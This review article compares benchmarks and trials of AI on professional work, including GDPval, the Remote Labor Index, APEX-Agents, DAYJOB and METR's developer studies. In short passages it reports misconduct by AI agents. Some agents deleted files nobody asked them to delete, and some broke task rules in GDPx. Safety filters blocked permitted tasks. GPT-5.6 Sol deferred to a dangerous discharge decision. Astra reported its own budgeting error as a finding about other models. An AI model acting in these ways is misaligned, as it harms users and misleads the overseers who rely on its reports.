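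Passing the corrected line still does not show that a model equals a profession. For each task, graders compared the model's work with one professional's deliverable. OpenAI did not publish results for a second professional doing the same tasks, so we don't know how often one good lawyer's memo would beat another's. Five tasks are also a tiny sample of a lawyer's work, and the average over 44 occupations hides large differences. At launch, every model did badly in some occupations, while several came close to parity in others.

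A win-or-tie rate also doesn't measure how much better or worse the model's work is. A memo that loses because it is slightly too long counts the same as one that gives dangerous advice. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. In about 29% of the ratings, the experts judged the work unfit for use, including about 3% in which they judged it "catastrophic", for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. In another 23%, they thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. In the rest, they considered the work usable but weaker than the professional's.

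The catastrophic failures are less than 2% of all GPT-5's deliverables, but even that rate would be alarming in a hospital if nobody checked the work. Experts did not rate the professionals' losing deliverables in the same way, so the study can't show how often people make comparable mistakes.

Because someone has to check the work, a high win rate saves less time than it might seem to. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the job from scratch if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

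M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R the review time, w the model's win rate and H the time the expert would need alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took less than five minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the total comes to about 360 minutes. The model worked 90 times faster than the expert, but using it would have saved only about 11% of the expert's time. If the win rate rose to 60% and nothing else changed, the total would fall to about 275 minutes.

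These results are evidence about work products from self-contained tasks. Graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified, and OpenAI left out work that depends on talking to other people, on extensive unwritten knowledge, or on a company's own software. In one experiment closer to open-ended work, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find particular data, how to approach the problem, and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment has no human scores on the shortened prompts, and people might have struggled too. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the experiment doesn't show whether current models have the same difficulty.

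### The Remote Labor Index

Most of the 240 projects in the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) are jobs that freelancers had already done for clients. The researchers assembled the projects for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that tests models and supplies training data. They recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. The freelancers had logged an average of more than 2,300 hours on the site. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. Half took a person more than 11.5 hours, and a few very long ones raise the average to 28.9 hours.

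The AI agent receives the client's brief and input files, and submits its work. Three evaluators, told to think like a "reasonable client", compare this work with the freelancer's deliverable. The agent succeeds if most of them judge that such a client would accept its work and that it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds, and is close to a win-or-tie rate. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet every item in a rubric and still fall short of professional standards.

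The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost all the AI work failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each rejected a random 97% of the projects would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work improved and became harder to judge.

Unlike GDPval's graders, these evaluators also knew which deliverable was the professional's, which may have made them harsher on the AI's. But many of the failures were too obvious for this to matter much. Of the AI deliverables, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, and 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes. Others produced several views of a house that changed from one picture to the next.

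When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. It succeeded on six projects, worth $1,720 out of a total of about $144,000. Agents succeeded mostly on projects involving sound effects, logos and advertisements, written reports, and interactive charts for the web.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported much higher scores for three newer models. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, also lists Fable 5 at 15.8%.

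Some accounts, including Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 464*, give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, but that figure was provisional. Evaluators had covered only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%.

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects both better models and a better harness. At launch, each agent had a budget of $30 per project. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety ran the models in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI and added support for operating graphical programs. Each model had a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. A second agent also criticised each deliverable as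 a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it.

The Center for AI Safety says the critic improved results but doesn't say by how much. It also reports no results for older models in the new harness, so readers can't tell exactly how much of the rise came from the harness. A different harness can change a score. In the original study, GPT-5 completed about four projects using typed commands and about two using a graphical desktop.

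The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is the clearest evidence that the models themselves have improved. Both ran in Claude Code with the same applications and the same kind of critic, and Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. It had three times the budget, but the Center for AI Safety had chosen both budgets so that the models would seldom run out. The leaderboard has no confidence intervals, but with 240 projects the margin of error on a score near 16% is about four or five percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differ by only about five projects, which could easily be due to chance.

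Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the rates at which human evaluators accepted the same models' work.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an AI judge can go wrong. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to see this, and current agents are bad at using such programs. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so rankings such as those of GDPval-AA can be useful even when an AI judge is a poor guide to whether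 a client would accept the work.

### Why the two benchmarks diverge

Brand and Burnham compared the two benchmarks in February 2026, when their top scores were 70 percentage points apart.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Experts wrote them, drawing on their own work | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical output | Text, spreadsheets and slides | Designs, 3D models, video and audio |
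| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Information supplied | Everything the task requires | Everything the task requires |
| Conversation with the client | None | None |
| Top score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The type of output probably explains much of the gap. More than half of GDPval's tasks rely on research, and models are generally better with text than with images, sound or video. The Remote Labor Index favors visual and audio work because evaluators must be able to judge each project by viewing or listening to it in a web browser. Mazeika and colleagues therefore excluded back-end development, the part of a website's programming that visitors don't see. Current models are good at programming, so the benchmark may understate how much freelance work they can do.

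Software also limited the models on the Remote Labor Index and caused some of their early failures. One early setup was the Linux desktop that could not run Photoshop. In the other, agents had to use a separate AI model, Veo 3, to make videos, so their work was subject to its weaknesses, including trouble displaying text accurately. The July desktop had many more programs but still ran Linux, so models edited images in GIMP, a free alternative to Photoshop.

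Brand and Burnham also pointed to the longer projects in the Remote Labor Index, and GDPval's launch results did show lower win rates on tasks that took people longer. But the kind of work seems to matter more than its length. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the index's projects by human working time in July, success did not fall as the hours increased, and if anything rose slightly. Models still failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

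Both benchmarks supply the context and use a single prompt, so these features can't explain the gap. They do limit what either score can show about open-ended work. A freelancer may start with only a brief and some files, but an office worker usually has to search several systems for the relevant information. In APEX-Agents, a third benchmark in the review, the relevant files are mixed in with irrelevant ones. The low scores on the Remote Labor Index are not good evidence that models can't discover what a client wants, because most of the recorded failures were in making what the client had already described.

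GDPval's score may also be slightly too high. About 5% of its tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index each sample only part of digital work, so neither measures how well models do digital work in general. A law firm would learn more from GDPval's legal tasks than from either benchmark's headline score, and an animation studio would learn more from the Remote Labor Index than from GDPval.

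### Accountants against Claude Opus 5

People rarely take the tests that developers use to measure professional work. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports the results of a study in which some did. Mercor, the company that ran the study, hired 12 certified public accountants licensed in the United States. They averaged five and a half years of experience, although Barton calls them "junior".

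Each accountant worked without AI through four scenarios set at month-end, when accountants settle a company's books. The tasks, simplified from ones in Mercor's benchmark APEX-Accounting, required them to find the right numbers in the company's working files, do the calculations and produce a table of results.

The accountants scored about 37% on average, with individual scores ranging from 0% to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 of its attempts, each of which took less than ten minutes. It cost $0.21 for each criterion it met, compared with $10.35 for an accountant on the US median wage. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI help improved the accountants' work, but accountants using the model could not have scored higher than the model did alone.

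The accountants scored 37% on tasks that Mercor had originally designed to defeat AI models, so the score doesn't mean that they get most of their everyday work wrong. Mercor had added realistic requirements that were easy to miss and that built on one another, so overlooking a single number could ruin a score. The people who wrote the tasks expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The participants also had no previous knowledge of the company and no colleagues to ask, whereas at a real firm a colleague might well catch a missing number before the books were closed.

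Barton acknowledges that the tasks tested searching through files, following instructions closely and paying attention to detail, which are what models do best. They did not test communicating with clients or knowing what to ask. The study therefore supports a claim about well-defined accounting tasks, but it doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 could replace an accountant. It also included only twelve people and four similar tasks, too few to represent the profession or its work.

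Mercor also has a commercial interest, because it sells data and the services of human experts and benefits if AI developers believe that good tests need more of both. Barton writes that some benchmark tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build, which is work Mercor could sell. This is a reason to want an independent replication, although the company could have made the result sound more dramatic by leaving out the published caveats.

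On these tasks, the accountants in the study averaged 37%. OpenAI's o3 passed that average in the spring of 2025, and GPT-5 later scored about 69%, nearly twice the average. Without the accountants' scores for comparison, a reader might have misread these earlier models' results and concluded that o3 was hopeless at this work and GPT-5 mediocre, because the test was hard. An easy test without a human baseline can likewise make a model look better than it is.

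The Remote Labor Index has a milder version of this problem. Its professionals succeed on every project by definition, because their own deliverables set the standard. Another freelancer with the same brief and no chance to ask questions might sometimes fall short of it, so 100% may be too high a figure to compare with Fable 5's 15.8%. A lower figure would make the models seem less far behind professionals, though an eight-second video would still be a failure. The benchmark's makers could test this by paying other freelancers to redo a sample of the projects and mixing their work, unlabelled, with that of the AI agents.

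## Simulated workplaces with scattered information

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the worker everything the job requires. In an office, finding what you need is often a large part of the job. A junior banker who needs one figure may have to open several spreadsheets, work out which version is current, and notice an email that changes the question. Five benchmarks from 2026 test this kind of work by putting AI agents in simulated workplaces. The best agent's score at launch ranged from 3% to 24% across the five benchmarks.

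### What the agents have to find

In January, Mercor, the company behind the accountant study, released *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026). To build the benchmark, teams of bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers acted out 33 client projects for five to ten days each, with one expert on each project playing the client. The teams sent emails, did research and made spreadsheets and slides, leaving an average of 166 files per project. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can complete only by using those files. The agent has nine applications, including mail, chat and a calendar, but it can't search the web, and it fails a task if it takes more than 250 steps.

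In one APEX-Agents task, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. The instructions specify which share price and which earnings figure to use, but the agent has to find both. The required output is explicit in every task, so the benchmark tests how well agents find information much more than how well they work out an unclear goal.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), released in June from the University of California, Berkeley, presents a benchmark with equally definite goals. The team built it to check predictions that AI agents would surpass humans in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. More than 250 experts helped develop its 1,490 tasks, which cover 55 fields and draw on projects that had taken professionals days or weeks. The agent has up to five hours on a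 virtual computer with professional software.

Scripts check most of the results, often against a reference answer that the agent can't see. Sun and colleagues would therefore reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, which is also a substantial job, because the game's design is already settled.

AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis released in June, gives models far more material to search. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes 91 tasks from projects lasting several weeks, with the facts spread over thousands of files such as Slack threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports.

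SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and AI, published GDPx on November 2. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, software engineering, finance and law. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI developers wrote the tasks, and agents have up to eight hours for each. Under30CEO, a business site, describes the finance example, in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million and the agent has to find the facts about the deal in roughly 2,000 files.

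DAYJOB's requests leave more of the goal unstated. Its maker, Surge AI, sells training data and the services of human experts to AI developers. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes the healthcare and finance editions, in which agents have up to six hours. The healthcare requests average 49 words, compared with 337 in GDPval's public tasks, and come with about 20 files instead of one. One request asks only for "a brief document for this case for the upcoming M&M". The agent has to work out that M&M means a hospital's morbidity and mortality meeting, and what the attendees need to know.

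The tax edition followed on October 27. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes 50 workspaces with 1,789 files, including tax returns, payroll records and a photograph of a handwritten receipt. One client assumes its silo-services company operates only in Alabama, but a dispatch log shows crews working in five states. An agent that accepts the client's assumption will miss evidence of tax obligations elsewhere.

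The rules for passing differ, so these launch scores don't rank the benchmarks by difficulty.

| Benchmark | Maker | What counts as success | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents (January) | Mercor | Every criterion met | 24.0%, Gemini 3 Flash |
| Agents' Last Exam (June) | UC Berkeley | Full credit | 24.0%, GPT-5.5 in Codex |
| AA-Briefcase (June) | Artificial Analysis | Every criterion met | 3%, Claude Fable 5 |
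| DAYJOB: Tax (October) | Surge AI | At least 95% of criteria met | 10.8%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| GDPx (November) | SemiAnalysis | A pass on one attempt, averaged over three | 12%, Claude Opus 5.5 |

Like Mercor, Surge AI and the start-ups behind GDPx's tasks sell things that developers use to improve their models, so they have the same kind of commercial interest. Outsiders can check some of the tests. Mercor has published all 480 APEX-Agents tasks with their rubrics and model answers, and Surge AI has published all of DAYJOB's healthcare tasks and 50 of the 80 finance tasks. Sun and colleagues keep about 90% of their tasks private, which protects against contamination but makes it harder to see whether the tasks are fair.

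### Most of the criteria, few of the tasks

An agent can meet most of the criteria for a piece of work and still not complete it. Suppose a task has 20 independent criteria and an agent meets each one 95% of the time. It will meet all 20 about 36% of the time (0.95^20). If it meets each one 84% of the time, it will meet all 20 about 3% of the time (0.84^20).

Claude Fable 5 fully solved about three of the 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase (3%), and on average it met less than 83% of the criteria. The Decoder reports that no model got above 50% on 31 of the tasks, so even perfect work on the other 60 would have given Fable 5 an average of at most 83%.

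The simple calculation fails because real criteria are neither independent nor equally hard. One wrong figure in a spreadsheet can spoil a total, a chart and the final recommendation, causing the agent to fail several criteria. When failures cluster in some tasks like this, more of the other tasks have none. In the extreme case, the agent meets either all 20 criteria in a task or none of them, so an agent that meets 84% of criteria completes 84% of tasks.

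In the APEX-Agents results, the criteria a model meets are strongly clustered in the same tasks. Gemini 3 Flash met an average of 39.5% of the criteria per task and completed 24% of the 480 tasks. Of those tasks, 92 have one criterion and 79 have two. If Flash had an independent 39.5% chance of meeting each criterion, it would complete at most 14% of the tasks, even if all the rest had only three criteria.

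Differences in difficulty among criteria have the opposite effect. If an agent always meets 19 routine criteria but meets the twentieth, which depends on noticing a conflict between two files, 3% of the time, it meets about 95% of the criteria and completes 3% of the tasks. The best models' errors on AA-Briefcase seem to be partly of this kind. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that can be found only by combining several sources.

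Some criteria also conflict. DAYJOB's rubrics prohibit some actions, such as reporting a correct share price as an error. An agent that flags everything suspicious is more likely to find the real problem but also more likely to do something prohibited.

The share of criteria met may be the more useful figure for someone who plans to check and finish the work. Claude Opus 5.5 met every criterion in 24.7% of its attempts at DAYJOB's healthcare tasks and at least 90% of the criteria in 62.4%, so many of its failed attempts were nearly complete. How much work remains depends on which criteria the agent missed, and DAYJOB counts them all equally.

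Finley and colleagues give an example in which a missed criterion is decisive. A colleague asks whether anything should prevent a new client's first fund reports from going out that day. One share price is in South African cents, but somebody has entered it as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. An agent could find this error and still say the reports can go out once someone confirms the currency unit, without waiting for a correction. It might then fail only one of 20 criteria and pass under a 95% rule, although the client would receive badly wrong figures. The tax edition uses a 95% rule, so some of the 10.8% of attempts that passed may contain a serious mistake.

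GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the fund reports. It found two smaller pricing problems, with a net effect of $132,000, and recommended holding the reports, but it didn't question the price that overstated the fund by $25.7 million.

### Astra's 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam

The difference between partial and full completion also explains most of an apparent leap on Agents' Last Exam, from about one in four tasks completed to a score of 59.3%. PYMNTS reported the first figure, which matches the best full-completion rate in the original results. OpenAI listed the second for GPT-6 Astra in September.

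The two figures almost certainly measure different things. OpenAI doesn't name the metric in its table, but the table also lists Claude Fable 5, at 48.7%. Sun and colleagues found that Fable 5 fully completed only 22.0% of the tasks. Its average partial-credit scores in their tests were 63.4%, 34.1% and 5.2% on three sets of tasks of increasing difficulty, or about 40% overall when weighted by the number of tasks in each set. OpenAI's figure is much closer to that than to 22.0%, so it is probably a partial-credit score too. The remaining difference could come from a different harness, different settings or a changed set of tasks.

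Astra's 59.3% can therefore be compared with the other scores in OpenAI's table, but not with the original scores below 25%. Astra scored 10.6 percentage points higher than Fable 5 and 3.8 higher than Claude Opus 5. It probably completes more tasks in full than Fable 5 did, but a partial-credit score can't show how many more.

### The deadline Anna didn't ask about

One of the DAYJOB tax cases concerns Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and plans to sell it. She asks whether closing in October 2026 or January 2027 is better for her taxes. Under the usual US rules, she can exclude up to $250,000 of gain if she lived in the condo for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly told her that both dates would meet this requirement.

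However, the five-year period moves with the date of sale. If the sale happens after about the end of August 2027, the period would no longer include two full years in which Anna lived there, and she could lose the exclusion. A sale planned for January could slip by eight months if a buyer pulls out. Claude Opus mentioned the deadline in all five of its attempts, while Astra mentioned it in none.

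Astra failed to show initiative, which here means raising a problem that nobody asked about. Its answer to Anna's question was right and would have earned full marks on an exam with only that question. But Surge AI is reasonable to expect Astra to mention the deadline, because a warning would take one sentence and missing the deadline could cost Anna a great deal of money. An adviser might still defend the answer because Anna had asked about two dates and both were safe.

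In a more serious case from the healthcare edition, a clinician asks the agent to interpret some lab results before sending a patient home with steroids for "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually temporary facial weakness. The chart also records slightly slurred speech and neck pain that began after the patient moved heavy furniture. The rubric requires the agent to challenge the diagnosis, because these symptoms can be signs of a torn artery in the neck, and to recommend an urgent transfer to a hospital that can treat strokes.

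GPT-5.6 Sol considered the discharge reasonable. It wrote in its reasoning that facial weakness with neck pain could have a vascular cause, but then added, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary". The model evidently had the relevant medical knowledge and might well have answered an exam question about torn arteries correctly, but it didn't use that knowledge when the request suggested a different conclusion. A Grok model given the same chart recommended keeping the patient for emergency tests.

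In both cases, at least one model noticed what the request left out, so current models can show this kind of initiative, though not reliably. According to Surge AI, Claude Opus 5.5 told a separating couple who wanted to divide their retirement accounts that they weren't legally married, without verifying this. Surge AI chose these cases as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often each model misses something important.

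Professionals also need to know when not to act. No APEX-Agents task calls for deleting a file, but agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs. Tamindir reports that in GDPx's alignment tests, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts. A useful agent would warn Anna about her deadline without breaking rules or deleting files it wasn't asked to delete.

### How much the low scores prove

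The low scores would be easier to interpret if we knew how professionals score on the same tests. In the APEX-Agents study, experts who hadn't written or reviewed the tasks did 96 of them from scratch, taking 1.37 hours on average. This exposed minor faults in 10% of the tasks, which Mercor then fixed. But Vidgen and colleagues used the exercise to check the tasks and the time estimates, and don't report how often the experts met every criterion. In Mercor's later study, accountants averaged only 37% on tasks from their own profession, so people wouldn't necessarily score close to 100%.

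Requiring every criterion to be met lowers people's scores as well as models'. Half of DAYJOB's healthcare tasks have 48 or more criteria. A doctor with an independent 98% chance of meeting each of 48 criteria would meet them all only 38% of the time. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and a doctor could therefore be much smaller than it looks from the model's 24.7% score.

Errors by the AI judge have a similar effect, so longer rubrics need more accurate judges. The judge in APEX-Agents wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that human experts had marked as met. This does little harm with four criteria per task. If a judge made such errors independently and at that rate on a task with 48 criteria, it would reject about 60% of flawless work. DAYJOB uses a different judge, which opens the files and recalculates figures, and its errors may be rarer or may cluster on ambiguous criteria.

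A judge could also favour its own company's models. Gemini 3 Flash was the judge and the top scorer in APEX-Agents, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the DAYJOB editions in which Claude Opus 5.5 came first. Vidgen and colleagues checked 84 of Flash's verdicts on its own work and found one criterion wrongly passed, which is similar to its error rate on other models' work. This is some evidence against favouritism, but the sample is small.

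Some of the tests are also hard because their makers selected hard tasks. APEX-Agents let the experts who wrote its tasks try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and then revise them. Those three models all scored about 18% in the final test. The task writers did not have access to the two highest scorers, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. We would expect this pattern if the writers had, in effect, removed tasks that the first three models could do. But Flash also used about eight times as many tokens per task as Gemini 3 Pro, so selection may not fully explain the gap.

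The hardest part of Agents' Last Exam has a more obvious selection effect. Sun and colleagues put 38 tasks in a group for the hardest workflows, on which most agents completed nothing. The group's average full-completion rate is below 1%, but this mostly reflects how they chose the tasks. GPT-5.5's score of 22.7% on a broader set covering all 55 fields is more informative.

SemiAnalysis found that safety filters, which block requests that appear dangerous, also lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra in the cybersecurity, biology and alignment parts of GDPx. Without those three fields, Astra rises from third place to first. A blocked task still leaves the customer without the work, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the skill.

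Filters in those fields can't explain the results in law and finance. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Since all 11 fields count equally, Opus 5.5's overall 12% means it averaged nearly 15% in the other nine. A zero for every model could mean that the legal work was far beyond them, or that a single requirement or fault in the grading made them all fail. Mercor's lawyers also wrote realistic tasks with scattered files, and Gemini 3 Flash, a much older model, completed 25.9% of those, so GDPx's zero is poor evidence that models can't do legal work.

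The harness made a large difference on Agents' Last Exam. Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 13.2% of the tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, and 20.4% in Cursor, another coding tool. GPT-5.4 completed 7.2% in Codex and 20.5% in OpenClaw. A low score in one harness may therefore be a poor guide to what a model could do in another. But Sun and colleagues found that, among well-built harnesses, the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice of harness. Only 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit, so it wasn't a common obstacle.

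The test instructions for both APEX-Agents and DAYJOB tell the agent not to ask for clarification. A real adviser could phone Anna and ask how firm her buyer was, and a junior banker could ask a colleague which spreadsheet was current. In these tests, a model can't earn credit for asking a good question, and one that would have asked may score lower. In Mercor's survey of 227 professionals, messages and meetings took up nearly 28% of working time, and these tests leave out most of that work.

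Scores are also rising quickly. On DAYJOB's finance tasks, Claude Opus 5 met every criterion in 11.3% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 23.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% and Astra 21.5%. Finley and colleagues tested all four in the same harness with the same limits, so the gains come from the models or their settings, not a better test setup. The 24% scores from the first half of 2026 come from models that developers have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to what the newest agents can do with a folder of unsorted files.

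## Trials and case reports from real work

An agent in a simulated workplace such as APEX-Agents or DAYJOB works alone and can't ask anyone questions. Most people who use AI do so in conversation, and they decide what to tell the model and whether to follow its advice. Controlled trials can measure how well this works by randomly assigning people or tasks to a group with AI or a group without it. A large difference between the groups is then probably due to the AI rather than to the kind of person who chooses to use it.

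### Medical advice for members of the public

Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmark papers, and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere ran a randomised trial of medical advice with nearly 1,300 people in the UK. Participants were given scenarios written by doctors and had to identify the likely condition and choose what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives two examples: a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath.

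Some participants used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used search engines and other ordinary sources. AFP's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) reports that people with a chatbot identified the condition about a third of the time and chose the right action about 45% of the time, and that the control group did just as well.

The same models performed well on standard medical tests, which involve no human users. Much of their knowledge therefore never reached the participants. The researchers found that people often didn't know what information the chatbot needed. The chatbots gave very different answers to slightly different wordings of a question. They also mixed good advice with bad, and people couldn't easily tell the difference. Some participants misunderstood the advice or ignored it.

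The first problem also counts against the models, even though it looks like the users' fault. Part of a doctor's job is to get the relevant facts from patients who don't know which facts are relevant. A patient may not think to mention that a headache came on suddenly, so the doctor asks. A lawyer has to do the same when a client says that a deal "feels wrong".

Rebecca Payne, the study's lead medical practitioner, concluded that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The trial only partly supports that conclusion, because it compared chatbots with search engines, not doctors. The participants were also describing someone else's illness from a written scenario, and might have left things out when talking to a doctor too. All three models date from 2024, nearly two years before the results appeared in *Nature Medicine*, and newer models' questions may be better. But the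 trial is good evidence that a model's exam score can be a poor guide to how much it helps its users.

### Developers who felt faster

METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, ran a trial with expert users. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

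The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. They reported how long each task took, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

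Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time their work took by 24%. Economics experts predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. The work actually took 19% longer with AI, so a job that would take two hours without it took about two hours and 23 minutes. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

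This result reflects how developers worked with a tool, which depends on more than the model's own competence. A model might write a correct repair in five minutes, but the developer could still lose time overall by taking two hours to check it. A much weaker model might save time if the developer used it only for dull, simple tasks. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to this setting, and the researchers warned against concluding that AI isn't useful elsewhere.

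The gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured is a good reason to be careful with testimonials, such as the customer quotes in launch announcements or Latent Space's praise for Astra. People who use a model all day can misjudge how much it helps them. METR still uses surveys but called them "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately (METR, 2026).

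The trial also contained little open-ended work. Becker and colleagues asked the developers to break up any job that would take more than two hours, so developers had usually decided how to divide a large problem before the coin toss that determined whether they could use AI. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they held back large open-ended projects because neatly defined tasks suited the study better, and important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI.

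### Why METR's second estimate differs

METR began a larger trial, covering more than 800 tasks, in August 2025, when developers were starting to rely on coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) gave separate estimates for developers who returned from the first trial and for new recruits.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
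| Second trial, 10 of the original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither group's result alone establishes a speedup. However, METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than these estimates, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

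Suppose a developer has ten two-hour jobs, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five. AI would save five of the 20 hours, or 25%. If the developer submits only the five jobs that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will measure no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people unwilling to work without AI. Some developers left tasks unfinished if they couldn't use AI for them, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

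These problems make the second trial a poor measure of how much time AI saves. But when developers hold back the tasks that suit AI best, any speedup looks smaller, so this can't explain why the estimate moved towards a speedup. Better tools are the most likely reason. The developers may also have learned to use AI better, and the new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

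The developers' reluctance is some evidence that they valued the tools, though not necessarily because the tools saved time. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. People may prefer an easier way of working even when it is no faster, and participants in the first trial felt that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### AI on Epoch's own work

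A case report can show what a model does without help. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task.

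*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch graded models' work with rubrics that set the standard it expects of employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The rubrics gave partial credit, and Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

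The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into practical experiments.

Astra ran a pilot experiment to test other AI models but set the token budget, the limit on how much text a model can process or produce, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when they were a case of under-elicitation, meaning that the test didn't let the models show what they could do. Astra could run the experiment, but it didn't recognise that its own mistake had caused the surprising result, and its report would have misled anyone who relied on it.

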